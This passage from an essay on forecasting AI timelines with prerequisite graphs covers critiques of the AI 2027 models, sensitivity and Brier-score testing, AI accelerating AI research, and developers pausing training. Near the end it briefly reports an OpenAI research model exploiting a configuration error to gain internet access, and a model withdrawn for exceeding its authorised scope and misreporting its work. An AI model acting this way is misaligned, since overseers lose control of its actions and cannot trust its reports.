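| Overlap | 2 shared arrows out of 5 that either expert drew | 40% |
| Edits to turn one graph into the other | Reverse one arrow and add one | 2 |
| Simple agreement | Same verdict on 9 of 12 possible arrows | 75% |
| Agreement beyond chance | (75% − 58%) ÷ (100% − 58%) | 0.40 |

The 58% is the agreement expected if the experts had placed their three and four arrows at random. Simple agreement is misleadingly high because most possible arrows are missing from both graphs. Counting edits has a similar flaw. In one of Kumar and colleagues' comparisons, Llama 3.3 found only 8% of the true arrows on average, yet its graphs needed the fewest edits for their size because it drew few arrows and therefore few wrong ones. For forecasting, it also makes sense to compare the order of capabilities that each graph implies. If Expert 1 added an arrow from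 A to C, the graph would have one more arrow but imply the same order.

High agreement among experts doesn't make a graph accurate. Suppose each of five experts has a 30% chance of accepting a certain wrong arrow. If they judge independently, the chance that all five accept it is about 0.2%. If all five rely on the same textbook, it is 30%. Language models trained on much the same text are closer to the second case, as are researchers from one school of thought. For agreement to be informative, the experts would need different training, and their graphs would have to be collected before they talked to each other.

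Disagreement is easier to interpret. If one expert says that B must come before C and another says the reverse, at least one of them is wrong. The disputes at the 2009 workshop and in that year's survey show that some specialists were mistaken about the order, or that several orders were possible. Gruetzemacher and Paradice repeat an analogy from the workshop's organisers that fits the second explanation, in which human-level AI is a mountain peak with many routes to the top, and climbers can't easily tell which is easiest until they get there.

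### Whether a wrong map is better than none

Cremer and Whittlestone expect any map to contain mistakes. A milestone that researchers don't understand well will probably turn out to have several parts, and new connections may turn an ordinary node into a canary. They argue that an explicit map is easier to correct than researchers' unwritten ones. If C arrives without B, everyone can see that the hard arrow from B to C was wrong and remove it while keeping the rest. A forecaster who never drew the arrow can decide afterwards that B wasn't essential. Cremer and Whittlestone also suggest automatically collecting new papers on each canary, using forecasting platforms to predict when it will arrive, and funding research to test the arrows.

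This is a good reason to write a graph down, but the first version still isn't safe to rely on. An official who waits for B as a warning of C will discover the mistake only when C arrives. People also can't correct a graph unless they can check its nodes. Nobody can remove the arrow from reusable representations to mathematics until they agree on whether today's models have such representations. The mapmakers could have prevented this by giving each milestone a test as specific as the one for making coffee, and stating in advance which result would make them delete each arrow.

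## How dated graph forecasts are tested and how they have fared

A forecaster can put every capability in the right order and still date them all ten years too early, so the dates and compute thresholds on a graph have to be tested separately from the order. The AI Futures Project's models are the best example of how people test these numbers. The group published its simulation code, outsiders criticized it in detail, and the group has since replaced the model and graded its own predictions.

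These models are imperfect examples of prerequisite graphs. One version of Lifland and Jurkovic's April 2025 model was a single chain of gaps, and the other was little more than a trend line.

### Running a model on the past

To backtest a graph, a forecaster could use only information available by the end of 2021 to calculate when each capability should arrive, then compare the results with what happened by 2026. Failing a fair backtest is a serious problem for a model, but passing is less impressive because it is hard to keep hindsight out.

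Hindsight most easily biases a test through the choice of nodes. Suppose that in 2021 researchers had ten promising ideas for improving language models, and a later capability turned out to need three of them. Someone who draws the graph in 2026 will include those three and leave out the other seven. A forecaster picking three at random in 2021 would have had a 1 in 120 chance of choosing the same ones. Deleting all the data from after 2021 doesn't remove the bias, because the nodes were chosen with knowledge of what happened later. The weights are biased in the same way if a modeller tries twenty growth rates and keeps the one that works. The only complete protection is to test a graph whose nodes and weights were written down before the events.

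*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal, reports a more limited check. The April 2025 model has a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, which rises as systems approach the superhuman coder. Lifland and Jurkovic set its present value to about 1.1, but nothing in the formula fixed its past values. When titotal ran the formula backwards with Jurkovic's numbers, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the effect of AI tools over that period was 3% to 30%. To fit both the present and 2022, the formula would need a multiplier of only about 1.17 at the superhuman coder, whereas Jurkovic estimated 5.5. The test compared two of the forecasters' own beliefs, so hindsight can't explain the mismatch.

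The physicist titotal also compared the model's median time-horizon curves with METR's past measurements. The forecasters' "exponential" curve grew faster than exponentially once they added the research speed-up, and it matched the data only loosely. Their "superexponential" curve, which grows faster than exponentially even without the speed-up, matched worse. Lifland, replying for himself and Daniel Kokotajlo, another of *AI 2027*'s authors, agreed to explain the exponential case more clearly. But he said they couldn't test every part of the model against data without leaving out very important factors. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the challenge but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match to the past. Some mismatch is forgivable if a model describes a change that has only just begun, but the modeller then needs other evidence that it has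 begun.

### Changing one number at a time

Modellers can also vary one weight at a time. This shows which weights the date depends on, but not whether they are correct.

In the superexponential version of the April 2025 model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

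time = T₀ × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a

The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months of work, which is 10 doublings away. Lifland required 10 years, or about 16 doublings. Without any speed-up from AI research, the formula gives these waits:

| Reduction per doubling | Months to Jurkovic's threshold | Months to Lifland's threshold | Months until the horizon is infinite |
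|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 20% | 20 | 22 | 22.5 |

The size of the reduction strongly affects the forecast, yet titotal found that the original simulation fixed it at 10% in every superexponential run. On this curve, the forecast barely depends on the starting horizon, even though METR's measurement of it was supposed to anchor the forecast. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the simulation's most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. In the formula, this change adds about 36 doublings but lengthens the wait for Jurkovic's threshold only from 29 months to just under 45. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, it would add more than 13 years.

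In May 2025 Lifland added uncertainty about the reduction. He conceded that his choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but defended the idea behind it. He argued that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, although nobody has measured the difficulty of either step.

A sensitivity test can also mislead if the modeller tries too narrow a range of values. The S-shaped curve that Lifland and Jurkovic fitted to RE-Bench scores needed an upper limit, and they assumed 2.0. They tried limits from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the forecast date hardly changed. But all of those limits are above 1.5, the score they counted as saturation, and a curve with a limit of 1.4 would never reach that score.

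The simulation didn't use the curve's dates. According to titotal, the code used each forecaster's own range for the saturation date, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the curve gave early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland said the curve had informed these ranges and agreed to make this clear in the write-up. He has a good case for setting the curve's upper limit by hand, since reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0, well above the level where an unrestricted fit flattens out. Still, readers who thought the saturation date came from the data misjudged how much evidence supported it.

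### Changing the shape of the model

Varying the weights can't reveal what a different structure would have given. To make this point, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, provided one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the measurements. They reach the two forecasters' thresholds at very different times:

| Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
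| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| The April 2025 superexponential curve, with research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| The horizon levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

METR had only 11 data points at the time, and the trend version of the model had about nine adjustable parameters, so the choice of curve was mostly a matter of judgement. The two fastest curves now look wrong. They reach a horizon of 1.5 months by mid-2026, but Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in early 2026 was about four hours, according to Naam.

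Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They maintained that their timelines model was still the best available and that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *The practical value of flawed models*, another response to the critique, describes setting the chance of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious. Lifland said his updated model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 even without such growth, and about 25% to 40% with it. He first wrote that the criticisms wouldn't move his overall median much, then added that they might.

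### The model that replaced it

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both versions with a single model that has no list of gaps. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI system that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The modellers extrapolate METR's time horizon, guess what horizon an automated coder would need, and work out how much effective compute that implies.

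The simulation then moves forward through time. Human programmers and AI systems write the code for experiments, and the company's computers limit how many it can run. What the company learns from each experiment depends on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The results make the company's software more efficient, which raises effective compute, so the next AI systems code better and have better taste. This loop causes no contradiction because each effect comes later than its cause.

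After the automated coder, the next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, with research taste as good as the top human researcher's. The model then estimates how quickly AI improves itself from there to superintelligence. With median settings, better taste alone isn't enough for ever-faster progress, because each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulated runs, each doubling takes less time than the last.

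The milestones still form a chain, but the date of the first now depends on a compute threshold, much as in Davidson's model. The seven gaps, the part most like a prerequisite graph, have been dropped.

The new model predicts later dates. With Lifland's median settings, the trend version of the old one had put the superhuman coder in January 2027, or September 2028 with exponential growth. The new one puts it in December 2031, which is roughly three to five years later. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference approximately as follows:

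| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Revised settings, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research needs computers for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |

The two years in the first row come partly from diminishing returns to research, which the old model's designers had left out without realising it. The old model also overestimated the speed-up from AI systems more capable than today's but less capable than the superhuman coder, and a programming error caused about half of that overestimate. The AI Futures Project writes that improvements to the model changed its forecasters' views more than new evidence did. Only about 0.6 years of the difference came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the forecasters had expected.

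Every run of the April model left out computers for experiments, so the spread of its dates reflected only uncertainty about the weights and a little of the uncertainty about structure, through its choice of growth curves. The new model gives only a 9% chance that the superhuman coder will arrive before the old trend version's median date. Lifland had partly allowed for this by setting his own median at 2030, later than his model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes. In December he again chose a later date than the model's for the automated coder, mid-2032 rather than late 2030. Adjusting for unknown mistakes is sensible, but the size of the adjustment is a guess.

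The assumed shape of the trend still affects the forecast as much as all these corrections combined. When Kokotajlo switched the new model from superexponential to exponential growth and kept his other settings, the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of recent years, exponential growth gave a date of 2030.

In other models, the input data can affect the forecast more than the model's structure does. Davidson's model gave 2040 for AGI with his original settings. According to the AI Futures Project, updating it for the faster growth in compute and algorithms since then moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

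### Scoring milestones as they fall due

A modeller doesn't have to wait for the target. If a graph gives node C a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, anyone can check in January 2027. The usual measure is the Brier score,

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

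Suppose a graph gives each of five milestones an 80% chance of arriving this year, while a forecaster using a trend line gives each 60%.

| Outcome | Graph's score | Trend forecaster's score |
|---|---|---|
| All five arrive | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Three arrive | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| None arrives | 0.64 | 0.36 |

If all five milestones arrive, the graph does much better than the trend forecaster. How strongly this favours the graph depends on whether the milestones are independent. If they are, this outcome had a 33% chance under the graph's forecast and an 8% chance under the trend forecaster's, so the result favours the graph by about 4 to 1. If the milestones always arrive together, the chances were 80% and 60%, and the result favours the graph by only 1.3 to 1. Each forecaster's Brier score is the same in both cases.

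Milestones on a prerequisite graph are especially likely to arrive together, because one late node delays everything that depends on it. For n milestones with a correlation of ρ between each pair, the average result carries about as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Fifteen milestones with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two.

*AI 2027* tells one story without attaching a probability to each event, so it can't be given a Brier score. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that he and his co-authors had tried to make the broad outline likely but had to fill in many details that they thought individually unlikely. He recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the goals of the AI systems in the story. If a scenario contains 20 details with a 20% chance each, a perfectly calibrated author should expect 16 of them to be wrong.

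In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project scored the scenario's quantitative predictions by pace, where 1 means that a quantity moved as fast as predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. The forecasters put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, with a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 were about compute, which was mostly on pace. The forecasters preferred the lower category figures because compute isn't where their main uncertainty lies.

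OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company's did in the scenario. The scenario had predicted a gap of three to nine months between the leading American company and its rivals, and the forecasters now put it at zero to two months. They thought most of the qualitative predictions were on pace, but some were easy, such as the description of how companies train a model to follow written rules, which was already true when they published it.

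The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction they are compared with. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve displayed with the scenario. That curve contained an error, and titotal had already pointed out that it didn't come from the model. A forecaster can avoid this ambiguity by archiving the simulation's exact output on the day of publication.

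Progress also fell behind the forecast on how much AI speeds up AI research, but largely because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the starting point. After *AI 2027* was published, METR released a study in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. The AI Futures Project now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had previously assumed for the start of that year. The new figure is also an estimate, so this part of the grading compares two judgements.

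In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. The two grades aren't fully comparable, because the second left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been badly wrong. The forecasters judged the scenario's section on mid-2026 more of a miss. In that section, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and gives them priority for computing power, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was on public attention to AI. They did better on the gap between the best Chinese and American models, which was about seven months, compared with six in the scenario.

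A pace score also assumes that events are following the predicted route and that only their speed is uncertain. If AI systems reached a milestone on time by a completely different route, the score would still be 1, even though the arrows leading to that milestone would be wrong.

### Comparison with a plain trend

Almost everything in AI has been growing, so a forecaster can do well by predicting more of it. The weights on a graph are useful only if they beat a simpler rule. One way to measure this is

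skill = 1 − (error of the graph ÷ error of the simple rule)

which is positive if the graph did better.

The missed benchmark prediction illustrates the skill calculation. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% at the time of writing to 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%. The prediction was off by 10.5 points, while a prediction of no change would have been off by 2.5, which gives a skill of −3.2. This is one result over a few months, and it tests a number in the story rather than the list of gaps. Respondents to the survey behind Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also overestimated the benchmark score, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the figure was 81%. They underestimated AI companies' revenue, predicting only about half of it.

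The AI Futures Project's two gradings don't compare the scenario's record with that of METR's exponential or any other simple trend. The group's best guess is that extrapolating trends has worked better than intuition alone, and it thinks the old forecasts based on computing power have held up surprisingly well. Its examples include Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010, and Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who around 2000 settled on the late 2020s. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates haven't passed yet.

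In its August 2026 update the group relied even more on trends, adding two further ways to date the automated coder. One uses companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

time = doubling time × log₂ [(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which give about 21 months, or the spring of 2028. A current uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR considers biased downwards, would lengthen this to 33 months. A current uplift of 4, the figure from a survey of Anthropic's staff, would shorten it to 13 months.

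The time horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, which also share the rest of the model. The forecasters admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his settings for it. The agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be.

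The update also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which makes them clearer but harder to score. If a government slows development and the automated coder arrives late, the date alone won't show whether the forecast was wrong.

### How the forecasts have moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists both forecasters' median dates for AGI over several years, including these:

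| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 2035 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 and gave Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps as the main reason. This is the clearest case of a chain of prerequisites changing a published forecast. He said he was probably receptive to the argument because larger training runs had been bringing smaller gains. Lifland postponed his date by two years in July 2025, after corrections to the model and METR's study of programmers. By November he had postponed it two more years because of early results from the new model.

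The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reversed direction, moving Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR had revised its tests. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again.

The dates have moved both earlier and later, as one would expect if the forecasters respond to evidence, because they should already have made any revision they could predict. Given these revisions, an official who needs a date to within a year or two shouldn't rely on any one edition of the forecast. Nobody can judge from the revisions whether any of these dates is accurate while the milestones are still in the future.

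### Tests that graphs still lack

Sarma and colleagues conclude in a 2026 RAND review that AGI forecasting as a whole has too few resolved forecasts to check whether its probabilities are calibrated, and too little independent validation of its influential models. They want institutions outside the AI companies to challenge the models' core assumptions, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes, as researchers do in climate modelling. They also warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, which makes them hard to use as milestones in a ten-year forecast.

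The review advises governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios. Officials who do this should ask conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change with different levels of investment, and decide in advance what would make them reconsider. One trigger the review suggests is AI systems completing, without help, software projects that last several weeks. A dated graph suits conditional questions well, but its answers depend on the same untested weights as its dates.

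Language models wrote most of the text in the review's drafts, and the researchers who checked it caught overstated claims and citations to papers that don't exist. The review synthesizes published forecasts and includes no new test of any model.

The tests of the AI Futures Project's work all concern a single chain, a trend or a story. Critics ran part of the April 2025 model backwards and varied its weights and curves, and the forecasters graded the scenario's milestones. Neither of the two gradings gives a result for any of the seven gaps. RAND's review, titotal's critique and the two gradings report no backtest, Brier scores or comparison with a plain trend for a graph with joint and alternative prerequisites.

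MTAIR's branching graph would be a good candidate for a backtest. The team described it in 2021, so they chose its nodes without knowing what would happen afterwards. A researcher would still have to fill in any missing weights using only sources from that time.

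## What the graphs leave out of AI development

A graph can fail a backtest because its numbers are wrong or because it omits something that affects the dates. A network of yes-or-no nodes without loops can't easily represent that AI systems now help to build their successors, that they may succeed at a task one day and fail at it the next, or that a company can decide not to release them. Modellers can extend the network to cover most of this, but each extension adds more numbers to estimate.

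### AI systems that speed up AI research

A simple dated graph assumes that a step needing a year of research takes a year whenever researchers begin it. That assumption no longer holds at Anthropic. METR staff studied the company's research for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 and found that its models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this share very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and the share is right, research without AI's help would be going about 1.2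 times as fast as before.

The result also depends on the method. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

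*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several of the companies' own figures, which are more dramatic. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models.

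In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't speed up the company by as much. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people find such gains hard to judge.

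### Repeating the graph for each period

An arrow from AI capability back to research creates a loop, which a prerequisite graph can't contain. A modeller can remove the loop by drawing a copy of the graph for each year:

```
With a loop:   capability ──> research ──> capability

Repeated:      capability 2026 ──> research 2026 ──> capability 2027 ──> research 2027 ──> capability 2028
```

No arrow in the second version runs backwards in time, so the order is clear again, but the graph is much larger. A graph with 20 capabilities and 30 arrows, repeated for ten half-years, has 200 nodes and up to 300 weights. The modeller can keep each weight the same in every period and estimate only 30, but that is a strong assumption. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

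Suppose that four advances have to follow one another and the first takes 12 months. Each completed advance makes later research faster, but later advances may also be harder:

| Speed-up from each advance | Total time if all are equally hard | Total time if each is twice as hard as the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 months | 180 months |
| 1.5 times | 29 months | 78 months |
| 2 times | 22.5 months | 48 months |
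| 3 times | 18 months | 29 months |

In the last column, a speed-up of 1.5 saves more than eight years, but each advance still takes longer than the one before. At a speed-up of 2, the gains exactly offset the growing difficulty, so each advance takes the same time. Above 2, each advance takes less time than the one before. AI can therefore make research much faster without causing self-sustaining acceleration.

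Cunningham and colleagues turn this comparison into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They also draw AI progress as a directed graph, but their nodes are quantities, such as algorithmic efficiency, and they keep the loops. The loops cause no contradiction because today's level of efficiency affects its rate of improvement, which adds to tomorrow's level. Each arrow has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around a loop gives its strength. If the loops' strengths add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even with staff and compute held fixed.

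With their rough estimates, the condition for AI research becomes

1 × u × 6.5 > 1

The 1 is the return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in effort has accompanied about the same percentage increase in efficiency. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute grows about 2.7-fold. The unknown u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and it has to exceed about 0.15, or 15%.

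Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold speedup over 16 points works out to about 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and the fourfold figure is probably too high.

The twelvefold figure from the October polls would be about 17% a point if spread over the same 16 points. But the newer internal model probably scores well above Opus 4.8. If it were 25 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figure would be about 10% a point. The pace can double below the threshold, so the calculation is compatible with METR's finding that it has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and don't rule out passing the threshold soon.

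This version leaves out how revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. Including this effect requires estimating five more elasticities. The economic data are especially poor because investors fund much of AI companies' spending based on expectations.

### Where the speed-up runs out

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, limits how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster:

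overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes that share. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the project would go only five times as fast. A modeller can represent this in a graph by splitting a research step into coding, running experiments and deciding what to try next, then speeding up only some of those parts.

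Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues dispute his conclusion, applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's code. The company said its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa argues that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise the output of code only up to a limit. One reader calculated that the limit is double the earlier output if the other work used to take half of an engineer's time. An eightfold rise would then mean that engineers now write more code for each finished piece of work. Another reader described a similar effect, saying that AI let people test more product ideas but they found good ones about as often as before. Lines of code are therefore a poor measure for setting the weight on a feedback arrow.

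Cunningham and colleagues describe a related effect called a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55% of the original amount, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts it only to about 50%. Progress looks explosive for a while, then stalls until AI can improve the other process. Some processes also have a maximum efficiency. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

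These limits would disappear if AI systems did every part of research much faster than people, but it might still be hard to put many of them to work at once. In a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that progress by millions of virtual researchers could depend on how well their work can be divided, coordinated and recombined. He thinks models of very rapid AI progress are missing this parameter.

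If a discovery takes 40 experiments, each lasting three days and depending on the one before, it takes at least 120 days. Adding researchers can't shorten this by running the experiments in parallel. A prerequisite graph suits this problem better than a trend line, because the sequence of experiments is the graph's critical path. But nobody knows how many sequential experiments a future discovery will take, and better researchers might need only ten instead of 40.

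METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of major bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because it changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the study. Forecasters can also overestimate the obstacles. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Amdahl's law is a good reason to doubt that a tenfold gain in coding means a tenfold gain in research, but it doesn't show that the gain in research will be limited to twofold.

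### Skills that work only some of the time

If a task requires five correct steps in sequence, and an AI system gets each step right 90% of the time with independent errors, it completes the task correctly about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But someone using a yes-or-no graph would probably mark all five skills as reached and conclude that the system can do the task.

Checking the work can help a great deal. The last column assumes that a checker catches every mistake and that the system gets one more independent attempt at each failed step:

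| Reliability of each step | Whole task | Whole task with checks and one retry |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 59% | 95% |
| 95% | 77% | 99% |
| 99% | 95% | Almost 100% |

A system with 80% reliability and good checks beats one with 95% reliability and no checks, but a graph that marks both systems' skills as "reached" can't show this. It also can't show whether errors tend to occur together. If a system is 90% reliable at each step and the same few difficult tasks cause the failures at every step, it could complete up to 90% of tasks without retries.

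Real systems are uneven across tasks as well as unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues cite results published by Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people had 8 to 40 hours, but rarely solved complex debugging problems. Whether such a model has reached a node called "does AI research" depends on which problems count. Epoch AI found another gap when frontier models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* 30 times without improving, and their scores stayed far below those of expert humans. Averaging such results would hide these gaps, just as an overall capability index can hide a bottleneck.

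Modellers can split one node into several, such as debugging at 50%, 90% and 99% reliability. Each arrow then has to start from the level that the next capability requires. An assistant that suggests corrections to a programmer may be useful at 60%, while an agent that changes a bank's payment system unsupervised needs to be far more reliable. Three levels for each of 20 skills make 60 nodes, and the modeller has to estimate how long it takes to get from one level to the next. METR's 50% and 80% time horizons help with the lower levels, but only for tasks similar to the ones METR uses. A forecaster may have little evidence for estimating the last step, from 99% to the reliability a bank would accept.

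### Shared causes and workarounds

One new method can advance several skills at once. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability metrics it examined, and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. A forecaster who gave programming, mathematics and science separate nodes and separate estimates would have treated simultaneous jumps as a coincidence.

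Once reasoning training has been invented, a forecaster can fix the problem by adding a node for it, with arrows to all the skills it helps. In a simulation, an early breakthrough then moves the dates of all those skills together, much as one hypothesis in MTAIR's graph can delay two routes at once. Before the breakthrough, however, the forecaster has to add a node for a method that nobody has invented, then guess when it will arrive and which skills it would help.

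People can also make up for a skill that AI lacks. In METR's study of Anthropic, the company's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant and remained in charge, supplying judgement that the models lacked. If METR's estimates are right, most of a twofold speed-up came before autonomous research played a large part. This counts against treating "AI does research unaided" as a strict prerequisite for "AI makes AI research much faster", as a forecaster might reasonably have done before 2026.

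A graph can show human help as an alternative prerequisite, so that faster research needs either an autonomous AI researcher or an AI assistant directed by a person. But the supply of people limits the speedup. If a researcher spends half an hour checking work that would have taken her ten hours, she can work at most 20 times as fast, however quickly the AI finishes its share. Human help could then replace autonomy if the target is a doubling of speed, but not if it is a hundredfold increase. The arrow from autonomy to faster research can therefore mark an alternative or a hard prerequisite, depending on the target speed.

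Unknown workarounds are a more serious problem for the method than unknown common causes. A forecaster who overlooks a common cause gets the dates and their spread wrong. One who overlooks a workaround may treat a prerequisite as strictly necessary when it isn't, and an official may then wait for a milestone that the developers have skipped. A catch-all node for "some other route" helps account for unknown workarounds in the calculated dates, but it gives the official no specific milestone to watch for.

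### When developers hold back

In 2026, AI developers repeatedly chose to delay steps they could have taken, whereas a dated graph normally assumes that they take each step as soon as they can. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company was responding to a July incident involving its agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the level of cyber capability that its safety rules call "Critical".

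In September, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after cutting off internet access and repairing flaws that its test agents had found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

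OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what work it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A forecaster who assumed the capability was reached on the release date would have dated it too late.

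Anthropic then delayed a much earlier step in the process, putting off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). He says no incident prompted the delay of at least six weeks, which he calls "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

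A modeller could use his observation about the race to include such a delay. Each company reaches a capability once it is technically able to and has decided to go ahead, and the field reaches it when the first company does. Suppose one company could get there in March and its closest rival in May. If the leader waits six weeks, the field gets there in the middle of April. If the leader waits six months, the rival gets there first, in May. A company can therefore delay the field by no more than its lead, unless its rivals slow down in response.

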